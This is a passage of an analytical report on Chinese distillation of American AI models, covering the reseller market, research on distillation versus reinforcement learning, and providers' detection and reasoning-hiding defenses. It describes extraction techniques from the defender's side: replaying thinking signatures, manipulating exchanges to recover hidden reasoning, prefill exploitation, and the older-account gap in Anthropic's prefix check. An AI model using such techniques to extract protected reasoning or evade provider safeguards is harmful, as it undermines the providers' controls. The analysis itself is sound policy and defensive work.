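Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a Lawfare column published on 3 July, draws on Qian's research to argue that the US government cannot do much about any of this. Anthropic had just told lawmakers that Alibaba had extracted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Uren's reasoning has four premises:

1. Demand is huge. Students, developers, companies and hobbyists pay for access, so the market does not depend on labs that want to distill.
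2. Logs are a by-product. As long as people use the resellers, training data will accumulate without any lab running a campaign.
3. Sellers are replaceable. The trade is profitable enough for them to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban.
4. Washington will not risk its relationship with Beijing. Uren thinks that penalties on named companies would deter distillation better than action against resellers, but he points to the administration's decision not to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies.

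The first three premises imply that action against the market will achieve little, and the fourth, about trade politics, rules out going after the labs instead. Uren does allow that the export controls that briefly made Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models unavailable in June would probably have worked. However, they kept Chinese distillers out only because they blocked nearly everyone.

Demand is broad, but most of the evidence for it comes from a market with discounts of 70 to 90 percent. Many buyers would presumably switch to cheap Chinese models if they had to pay full price. Others seem keener on American models. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that cryptocurrency payments to resellers from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise above normal in the days after a new American model comes out. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing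 such payments, says its data cannot confirm the cause. The market would therefore probably survive a large price increase, but with fewer customers and fewer logs.

The claim about by-products is weaker, and it partly conflicts with the low prices. If the developers who spoke to Qian are right, log sales help pay for the discounts. Without buyers for the logs, resellers would have to charge more and would lose some of the users who generate the logs. There are thousands of resellers, but the organizations able to train a large model on their logs are few and well known. Bought logs have not replaced the labs' own campaigns. Alibaba still ran one, probably because it could then choose the tasks and make Claude write out its reasoning.

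Individual sellers are easy to replace, as Uren says. When Anthropic banned accounts in the campaigns it described in February, others replaced them within hours, as Just Security notes. One large operator lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, according to CNAS. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified have closed, with no sign that customers ran short of alternatives. But sellers also rely on things that are harder to replace, including payment services, cloud contracts and hosting in a few places. Raising the cost of these affects every seller at once, including new ones.

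Uren's premises therefore support only the narrower conclusion that Washington probably cannot close this market, though it may be able to make it smaller and more expensive. Because his premises do not cover chips, they cannot establish his wider claim that the US lacks the leverage to affect the Chinese AI ecosystem.

### What could squeeze the market

Payments are hard to block at the customer's end. Chinese users pay through WeChat and Alipay, which answer to Beijing, and 40 of the 100 resellers that Chainalysis surveyed also accept cryptocurrency. Washington has more leverage where resellers pay American providers. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column on the trade, describes account suppliers who use payment cards funded with dollar-pegged cryptocurrency. The Treasury could warn banks and card issuers to treat these payment patterns as a sign of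 financial crime, as CNAS proposes. This would cost little but would not affect accounts that run on free credit.

Cloud platforms look more promising, because they are American companies and some of the largest resellers want contracts with them. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or answers with the model's developer. It also has less to lose from distillation than Anthropic, since it earns money from many companies' models, including DeepSeek's. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account and network details with one another without breaking antitrust or privacy law. Stricter checks on who owns a new corporate customer would also make shell companies less useful.

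Prosecutors could charge sellers who use stolen cards or credentials, probably with wire fraud and computer crime, but the sellers are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues could not clearly identify the operators of 15 of the 17 services they studied. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The legal case is also weaker against someone who pays for a subscription and shares it, which breaks the provider's terms but is not obviously fraud.

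Host countries could help with some of these cases. CNAS scanned the internet and found the relay software concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the think tank recommends diplomatic pressure and requests for legal assistance. Singapore has more reason than Hong Kong to cooperate with Washington, but servers are easy to move. CNAS also recommends adding resellers to the Entity List, but that might not stop American companies from serving them, because BIS does not currently treat answering requests through an API as an export. CNAS therefore asks for a presidential order under emergency economic powers that would prohibit such services directly.

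Selling the models legally in China, with monitoring, would instead reduce demand for resellers. Some customers would pay more for a reliable service and a guarantee that they were getting the real model, and the provider would know who they were. But official prices are about seven times what resellers charge, so the most price-sensitive users would keep using resellers unless the provider offered a large discount. American companies would also have to drop restrictions they justify on security grounds. Beijing would have to agree as well, since Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment.

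Beijing has more direct power over the trade than Washington does. It regulates the payment apps and shopping sites, and some reseller traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, both state-linked. It has mostly tolerated the trade but has begun to worry about Chinese data reaching American companies. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that China's internet regulator opened an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot in September over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Customer requests that the two companies forwarded to Claude had included Chinese police and surveillance data. The investigation did not focus on Alibaba's much larger distillation campaign, which suggests that the regulator objects to Chinese data leaving the country rather than to distillation.

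## How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Washington would gain much from stopping unauthorized distillation only if Chinese models depend on it. US officials say they do. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call extraction campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and say the campaigns make training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. The US official who spoke to Reuters called distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) calls the technique essential to the rise of Chinese AI. The two people familiar with Chinese developers' work consider it only one of several factors, including engineering.

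These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The agencies describe a strategy, which may not have worked. Cheung's "essential" could describe anything the models needed, even if it explained little of their improvement. Only the US official's claim is about what closed the gap, and only that claim directly contradicts the two people who know the developers. The official and those two people all spoke anonymously, and each side has a reason to slant its answer. The published accusations don't settle the disagreement either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify how much distillation matters to China's AI sector.

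### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers, for an investigation that AsiaOne carried in November 2026. The documents show distillation spreading from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies then built software to collect the outputs automatically, and specialist workers prepared the material for training.

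Reuters describes three projects in detail. One, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, so that a smaller model could learn to organize such work.

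Beijing encourages distillation. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a package of manufacturing policies that supports it along with other kinds of model training. The government documents contain no instruction to companies to distill American models, however, and much of the official interest is in making AI cheap enough for factories.

The review is good evidence that distillation from American models is common in China, but much weaker evidence about Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek's best models. Its examples mostly involve small student models, and GPT-4o was already an old teacher by 2026. A lab that collects Claude's answers through false accounts has a strong reason not to mention them in its papers, so published research probably understates how much the leading labs distill. It may also overstate how much they gain, because papers about distillation cover projects that chose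 to use it and cannot show how the same model would have turned out otherwise. Cheung's evidence, which comes from Chinese papers of 2024 to 2026, has the same limitation. It shows a deliberate effort to acquire American models' reasoning, and some interest in avoiding detection, but not how much this improved the Chinese models.

### What a few thousand examples can teach

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the Shanghai Jiao Tong paper, contains better evidence because it reports tests of the student model before and after distillation. The researchers picked the 5,000 answers from o1's solutions to mathematics problems, choosing ones in which o1 checked and corrected its own work. The student, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was already a capable general model.

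After training, the student model wrote noticeably better answers to general questions unrelated to mathematics. Its scores on two tests of answer quality rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. It also became less likely to go along with a false premise in a question. The few thousand training examples had passed on a way of working through questions, but they had not added to the model's factual knowledge. It scored 10.4 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 10.6 percent before training. Its score on a broader Chinese test of factual accuracy fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5.

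In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a mathematics model on tens of thousands of o1's solutions. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21, with answers of roughly similar length. In their abstract, they describe this as surpassing o1-preview, but chance could easily produce a difference of one problem. In a caption, they call their model "the distilled O1-mini model", which suggests that o1-mini was the teacher. If so, their model scored well below its teacher. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which Alibaba had built for mathematics, but left its own score out of the comparison. The result therefore shows that distillation was an easy way to reach this score, but not how much of the score came from o1.

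Other research suggests that careful selection can make up for having much less data. Huang and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 project in which a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers outperformed models trained on larger, lower-quality collections. This suggests that additional examples of a style soon bring smaller gains. Once a student model has learned to check its work, another 5,000 demonstrations of checking can add little.

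Alibaba probably made 151 million exchanges with Claude because it wanted many skills, each of which needs its own examples. Software engineering also takes far more text to demonstrate than a mathematics problem does, and labs discard much of what they collect. The point at which extra data stops helping may be much higher for a model with trillions of parameters than for smaller models, but there is little public evidence about where it lies. A lab can, however, copy a narrow skill with very little data. If o1's 5,000 answers averaged 8,000 tokens, they came to 40 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of what MiniMax may have taken from Claude.

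### Why imitation has a ceiling

A student model trained only to imitate a teacher model rarely outperforms it. The training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers, so a perfect student would write exactly as the teacher does, including its mistakes. Most students fall short of perfect imitation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled a small Qwen model from a larger one. The teacher averaged 64.6 percent on three mathematics tests, and the student averaged 35.8 percent.

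A developer can raise the limit on a student model's performance by choosing which outputs it imitates. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in 40 percent of its attempts. If the developer checks the answers and discards the wrong ones, the student sees only correct solutions and may solve the problem more often than the teacher. A lab can also take different skills from different teachers, as the agencies say several Chinese companies did. Both methods supply only solutions that a teacher has produced.

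Reinforcement learning can. The student attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The resemblance to distillation is easiest to see in the formulas for a single training step. For distillation the change in the student's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

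and for the simplest form of reinforcement learning it is proportional to

$$r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \text{ written by the student}$$

As before, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives answer $y$ to problem $x$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the parameters that increases the quantity after it fastest. The reward $r(y)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both methods make certain answers more likely, but reinforcement learning uses the student's own answers and counts only the correct ones, so the teacher's ability doesn't limit the student.

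The weakness of this method is that it needs some successes to work with. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a student model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 128 attempts give it a 92 percent chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. If its chance on each attempt is 0.01 percent, that falls to about 1 percent, and the student will usually learn nothing from the problem. Training on a teacher's solutions can raise the chance per attempt from 0.01 percent to 2 percent, after which reinforcement learning can make the student reliable. Javaheri and colleagues saw this pattern in their own models, where reinforcement learning gave better results when the student had one attempt, but distillation did better when it had many.

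### Distillation and reinforcement learning compared

Javaheri and colleagues trained eight small models on the same mathematics questions, using distillation for one copy of each and reinforcement learning for another. They had the resources to combine the methods only for the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the three tests. The last column is the score with both methods minus the score with reinforcement learning alone, which is what the student would lose without a teacher.

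| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Lost without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |

Combining distillation and reinforcement learning worked best every time. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone, and also did so for two of the three larger models. The margin was wide for Llama-3.1-8B, at 64.7 percent to 36.6 percent.

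The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 84.7 percent after distillation and 79.3 percent after reinforcement learning. Before training, this model often wrote a computer program and then made up the program's output. The made-up output was often correct, so reinforcement learning rewarded this behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no such programs. A lab could therefore value a good teacher for correcting faults that reinforcement learning alone would strengthen.

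These figures help explain why informed people can disagree so sharply about distillation's share. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 30.6 points from distillation and reinforcement learning together. Distillation alone produced 26.6 points, or 87 percent of that gain. But reinforcement learning alone produced nearly all of it too, so removing distillation would have reduced the gain by only half a point, or 2 percent. Both percentages are correct because the gains from the two methods largely overlap.

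Washington should care about the smaller one, because its tools can only take the teacher away. That share is

$$s = \frac{A_{both} - A_{RL}}{A_{both} - A_{before}}$$

where each $A$ is an average score from the table. It varies enormously between students, from 2 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 22 percent for the Llama model and 62 percent for Gemma. All three Qwen students in the table are below 10 percent. Their teachers were also Qwen models, so they may have had less to learn.

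These percentages can't be applied to Kimi or GLM, because the experiments cover only mathematics, the students are hundreds of times smaller than a leading Chinese model, and none of the teachers was a frontier model. The results may also understate how much distillation helps, since each student was trained on one solution per question, far less than an extraction campaign collects. Earlier studies disagree about which method works better, and DeepSeek's researchers found that it depended on the size of the model.

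Distillation is probably worth more to Chinese labs than to American labs of similar skill, because Chinese labs have fewer chips. Reinforcement learning uses the most computing power of any part of a model's later training, since the model has to generate so many attempts. A lab with plenty of chips could do more reinforcement learning instead of distilling another model, and would lose little. Without distillation, a lab that is short of chips might have to accept a worse model or a later release.

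A lab that loses access to Claude can still distill from open-weight models or its own. Javaheri and colleagues describe how DeepSeek went through three cycles of distillation and reinforcement learning, each time using the improved model to write better examples for the next round. Answers from an American model could supplement or replace those examples, but the cycle also works without them. Unauthorized distillation from American models may therefore not be indispensable to Chinese developers, even if distillation itself is.

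### How far behind Chinese models are

The US official's claim concerns the gap with American models, so the size of that gap and when it narrowed both matter. Raschka published the latest comparison on 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka's figure of 93 days also includes the 29 days between that release and 3 December. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind.

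Results differ on other measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The four-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its own index, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. Neither average strictly compares China with the United States, since American companies also release open-weight models and some Chinese models are closed.

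The measured gap can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates from 17 benchmarks that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This difference would be expected if distilled models did well on familiar tests and worse on new ones, but also if developers had simply trained on material resembling the public tests, with or without distilling American models.

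Estimates of past gaps vary as much. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out on 23 July 2024, which means it had caught up with a model from 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which scores models against the best result of their era, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the Intelligence Index, compares DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a model older than GPT-4o, and puts it 9.8 months behind. No one could detect a modest effect of distillation by comparing numbers from different indexes.

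### Why the gap cannot show distillation's share

In that last series, the gap shrank from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The timing fits the US official's explanation, because the agencies say the extraction campaigns had begun by late 2024. But Chinese labs were also learning to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning over the same period. DeepSeek released R1, the best-known of these models, in January 2025. The 17-benchmark study finds the gap was smallest around then. If that is right, later campaigns did not narrow it further, although they may have stopped it from growing.

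Distillation's contribution is the difference between how far behind a Chinese lab is and how far behind it would be without American outputs. Only the actual lag can be observed. Raschka measured it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. If the model would otherwise have been 120 days behind, distillation gained Moonshot about a month. If it would have been 300 days behind, distillation gained nearly seven months. Raschka's measurement is equally consistent with both.

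A lag measured in months also depends on how fast American labs improve their models. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. The 93-day lag implies that the frontier had been rising by about 10 points a month. At 20 points a month, the same 31-point gap would be a lag of about six weeks instead of three months.

American open-weight models are a poor control group for measuring the effect of distillation. Amazon Ergo, the best of them, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi. Even if Moonshot had taken a great deal from Claude and Amazon nothing, that gap could also come from differences in the companies' engineers, data, model sizes and interest in releasing a leading open-weight model.

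The fact that Chinese models trail American ones also doesn't show how much distillation contributes. A lab that relied on imitation would stay behind because the model it copies has to exist first and limits how good the copy can be. But a lab with fewer chips would probably stay behind even if it never distilled.

### Evidence that could separate distillation from other causes

The cleanest test would repeat the experiment in the table on a much larger model. A lab would take two copies of a partly trained model, train only one on a large set of a frontier model's answers, and then give both the same amount of reinforcement learning. Repeating the test with several computing budgets would show how many extra chips a lab needs to make up for not having those answers. Chinese labs may have done something like this internally, since they need to know whether the data is worth collecting. American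 labs could run the test without breaking anyone's terms of use by using answers from their own models.

Training records would be nearly as useful. They could show which of a model's skills came from American models' outputs, at what stage of training the lab added those outputs, and whether scores rose as a result. A court case or a former employee might reveal such records. Proof that the training data included Claude's answers would reveal little about how much they helped, because the data could contain 5,000 useful examples or 50 million redundant ones.

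Outsiders without access to the labs can still watch what happens when the labs get fewer outputs from American models. American companies strengthened their safeguards in the autumn of 2026. If distillation matters as much as the agencies say, the labs that relied on it most should slow more than the others, and their progress should slow most in the skills they had been distilling, such as agentic coding. Comparing labs and skills would control for some influences that affect them all, including the pace of American releases.

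The first result, the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, is ambiguous. It supports the view that distillation matters to at least one leading lab, but only one anonymous source in The Business Times blamed the safeguards, and only in part. The safeguards could account for a week of the delay or several months. Z.ai also says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, it would be an example of the engineering progress that defenders of the Chinese developers emphasize.

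Later results will be harder to interpret because the US rule on chips in foreign data centers took effect on 19 November, soon after the new safeguards. Both measures affect labs that rent Nvidia chips abroad and also distill Claude. The most informative cases will be labs that depend heavily on either rented chips or distillation and hardly at all on the other.

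## Customer checks and detection by US AI companies

If Chinese labs depend on American models as heavily as US officials say, the companies that own those models could slow the labs by cutting off their access to the models' answers. The companies' defenses start when a customer opens an account and continue until the model returns its answer. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's methods, says the company aims to make distillers collect less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. That is more realistic than stopping them altogether, since these companies sell answers to millions of customers they do not know.

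### Checks at sign-up

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. To enforce a regional ban, a provider can check where a connection comes from and where the payment card was issued. These checks reveal little about who is using the account. A reseller with a server in Singapore and a card issued outside China can pass both checks, so the ban mainly stops people who don't try to get around it.

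By February 2026, Anthropic had found that fraudsters most often used its programs for education, security research and startups to get accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. Stricter checks also burden real students and new companies, which may have few documents to show. A provider that asks for much more documentation than its competitors will lose some honest customers to them, which limits how strict any one company will choose to be.

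### Finding campaigns in ordinary traffic

Once a customer has an account, the provider can run classifiers, which are programs trained to sort suspicious requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's example of a prompt they have to catch tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

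Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" in SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies ‘Exploiting’ AI Models*. Simple arithmetic supports him. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that belong to a campaign, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent requests it flags by mistake. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

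$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, and its classifier catches 90 percent of campaign requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. The table applies these assumptions to three campaign sizes from Anthropic's September figures.

| Campaign requests per day | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
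| 3 million (Alibaba's peak) | 2,700,000 | 997,000 | 73% |
| 200,000 (Zhipu's average) | 180,000 | 999,800 | 15% |
| 20,000 (Xiaomi's average) | 18,000 | 999,980 | 1.8% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent produces about a million false alarms a day here, whatever the size of the campaign. Most flags would be correct against Alibaba's campaign at its peak, but against Xiaomi's there would be about 56 false alarms for every correct flag. In the Xiaomi case, a provider that banned accounts after a single flag would mostly ban ordinary customers. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise the share of correct flags in that case to only about 15 percent.

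Providers can detect distillation much more accurately by judging accounts, or groups of accounts, on many requests at once. Suppose a provider investigates any account with at least five flags in its last 100 requests. If false flags occurred at random, fewer than one innocent account in ten million would reach that number. A distiller's account would reach it about 98 percent of the time even if the classifier flagged only a tenth of its requests.

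False positives, however, tend to affect the same customers repeatedly. A company that runs the same analysis on thousands of documents sends repetitive prompts, and so does a researcher testing the model on a benchmark. A classifier that mistakes one of their requests for distillation will probably mistake others too. Links between accounts, such as shared payment cards and synchronized activity, are therefore especially important, because they provide evidence of a campaign regardless of what the prompts look like.

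A provider that has identified a group of accounts can ban them all at once. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose significantly over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). 新智元 reports that the company takes down entire networks, so an operator can lose all its accounts when one is exposed. The number of bans is a poor measure of success because it would rise if OpenAI's detection improved, but also if distillers opened more accounts or replaced banned ones faster.

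### Hiding the model's reasoning

Limits on reasoning traces apply to every customer, so unlike bans, they also affect distillers the provider hasn't detected. OpenAI and Anthropic both show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic's older models also let customers write the first words of an answer and have Claude continue from there, which distillers could exploit. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic removed this feature from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onward.

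To test whether the original reasoning is worth protecting, OpenAI trained copies of a student model on either a teacher's exact reasoning traces or summaries of them. The students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, as Webindia123 reports, and kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning when they had more computing power to spend on each problem. By contrast, in the small-model experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning made up for most of what a student lost without a teacher. OpenAI's result suggests that good traces may be harder to replace for some skills, though the company has an interest in showing that its hidden reasoning is valuable.

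OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort that began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, and did so without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. Moonshot and DeepSeek had done something similar by replaying Claude's thinking signatures in new sessions.

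Anthropic's answer to that trick is a feature called preserved thinking, one of the defenses behind the results it announced in October 2026. The API does not remember a conversation between requests, so a developer's software sends the whole history back each time, including the signed blocks that contain Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the technical documentation, explains two checks that the API makes on each returned block:

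- The model check asks whether the current model may read the block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from earlier models, but no earlier model can read reasoning from Fable 5.1. A distiller therefore cannot take the newest model's reasoning to an older one that might be easier to trick.
- The prefix check asks whether everything before the block is unchanged, including the standing instructions, the list of software tools and all earlier messages. If anything differs, the API either rejects the request or drops the reasoning. A distiller who copies a signature into a new session has changed what comes before it, so the copied signature is useless.

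The prefix check has a large gap because the API enforces it by default only on accounts created since 31 August 2026, whereas the model check covers every account. On an older account, Claude still reads a block that fails the prefix check unless the developer has opted in to enforcement. Anthropic presumably made this exception to avoid breaking existing customers' software, but the exception also makes old accounts more valuable to resellers, at least until Anthropic finds and bans them.

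Neither check stops a distiller from asking for reasoning in plain text, as Alibaba did, so classifiers have to catch those requests. OpenAI combines the same kinds of defense. If a customer edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside software, because a distiller could get a model to copy its reasoning into those instructions.

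### What the drop in extracted reasoning measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says the new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more precise version, that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". A tenfold to hundredfold drop is a cut of 90 to 99 percent, so both figures refer to Claude's reasoning. Distillers also collect finished answers, computer code and grades, all of which a lab can train on, and the amount of these they collect may not have fallen as much.

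Anthropic describes its evidence as early, and distillers have had little time to mount an adaptive attack on the new checks, meaning one designed with knowledge of how they work. When the company published its figure, the prefix check had applied to new accounts for at most six weeks. Much of the traffic behind the figure probably came from distillers using methods developed against the old system, so a sharp initial drop would be likely even if they later found a way around the new one.

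Libon and colleagues cite two precedents: protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and tools meant to stop AI from copying artists' styles. Both kinds of defense passed tests against attackers who never changed their methods, then failed against attackers who did. They argue that a claim about a distillation defense means little unless it specifies how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has and what the API lets it do. Anthropic's range describes the distillers it faced in autumn 2026, and a better-prepared one could do better.

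OpenAI has at least simulated attackers that adapt. According to 新智元, it had six AI models take turns trying to extract protected reasoning from its systems. Webindia123 reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. These are large improvements on a harder kind of test, but at a 0.9 percent success rate, a million attempts would still produce 9,000 traces, more than the 5,000 answers that were enough to teach one student model to check its own work. The classifiers and bans would have to stop a campaign before it made that many attempts.

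### What a 90 to 99 percent cut leaves

The value of such a cut depends on how much a lab was taking. The next table shows how much would remain of four campaigns that Anthropic has reported. The last column gives the cut that would leave a lab with 4 billion tokens, Epoch AI's figure for distilling R1. It assumes that exchanges averaged 7,700 tokens, as in the MiniMax estimate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut | Cut that leaves 4 billion tokens |
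|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.51 million | 99.7% |
| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 | 96% |
| Moonshot, reported in February | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 | 85% |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 | already below |

Even the smallest cut in Anthropic's range would have left Moonshot's earlier campaign with too few tokens by this standard. Whether MiniMax had enough would have depended on where in the range the cut fell. Alibaba would still have had about 11.6 billion tokens after a 99 percent cut, which is more than enough. The table overstates what the labs started with because it treats every exchange as if it collected reasoning. But the standard of 4 billion tokens is rough, and some narrow skills need far less.

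The cut also slows a lab down. At its average pace, Alibaba would have collected 4 billion tokens in under eight hours. A 90 percent cut would stretch that to about three days, and a 99 percent cut to about a month. Three days hardly matters, but a month could matter a good deal to a lab that wants a new American model's answers in time for its own next release.

Defenses can also make distillation more expensive. If a distiller still pays for every query but gets usable reasoning from only one in ten or one in a hundred, each usable trace costs 10 to 100 times as much. The price of 4 billion usable tokens would rise from $100,000 at list price to between $1 million and $10 million, and the upper figure is more than DeepSeek's published training cost for V3. Even defenses that don't prevent distillation could therefore change a lab's plans, particularly if it has little money.

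### What legitimate developers give up

Some of this burden falls on customers who have never distilled anything. Anthropic tells developers to pass the prefix check by making their software append-only, meaning that it may add to a conversation but never change what came before. Many programs do make such changes, for example by updating the date in the standing instructions, shortening old search results, summarizing early messages or adding a tool partway through. On a newer account, the developer has to choose whether a request with such a change fails with an error or continues without the affected reasoning.

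These errors can also be hard to find. A developer testing with an old account may see none, while customers using the same program with newer accounts get them immediately. Conversations that move from Fable 5.1 to a cheaper Claude model lose Fable's reasoning while the cheaper model is answering. Anthropic's own programs, such as Claude Code, need no changes, so independent developers have to do most of the extra work, and some of them compete with those programs.

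Hidden reasoning also makes AI agents harder to supervise. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) describes searching the logs on his computer for Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on a summary. O’Shei, a developer, adds that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the reasoning is often the first sign of an agent going wrong. A summary may leave out the step that would have shown the problem.

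Providers could reduce this drawback by giving full traces to customers whose identity they have verified. According to patrick, Anthropic already requires an enterprise agreement for the full output. But some resellers set up shell companies to get enterprise contracts, and a lab could do the same. Identity checks therefore matter more as a provider reserves more for trusted customers.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

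The best evidence that these safeguards have affected a Chinese lab is still the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 (carried by The Business Times). Only one of Reuters' two anonymous sources attributed the delay to the safeguards, and only partly. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The explanation is plausible because Z.ai had used Claude to clean up reasoning traces for training, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled cybersecurity skills from leading American models. A lab that worked this way would notice if reasoning became harder to get. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. Training a model that much larger can easily take longer than planned, and someone close to the company may prefer to blame American safeguards.

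The same person said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule on foreign data centers then threatened to push the release into 2027. If the end of the year was a revised target, the safeguards and all other causes besides that rule had together delayed the model by at most about two months. Two months is a noticeable delay for a company that competes on frequent releases.

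### What the government adds

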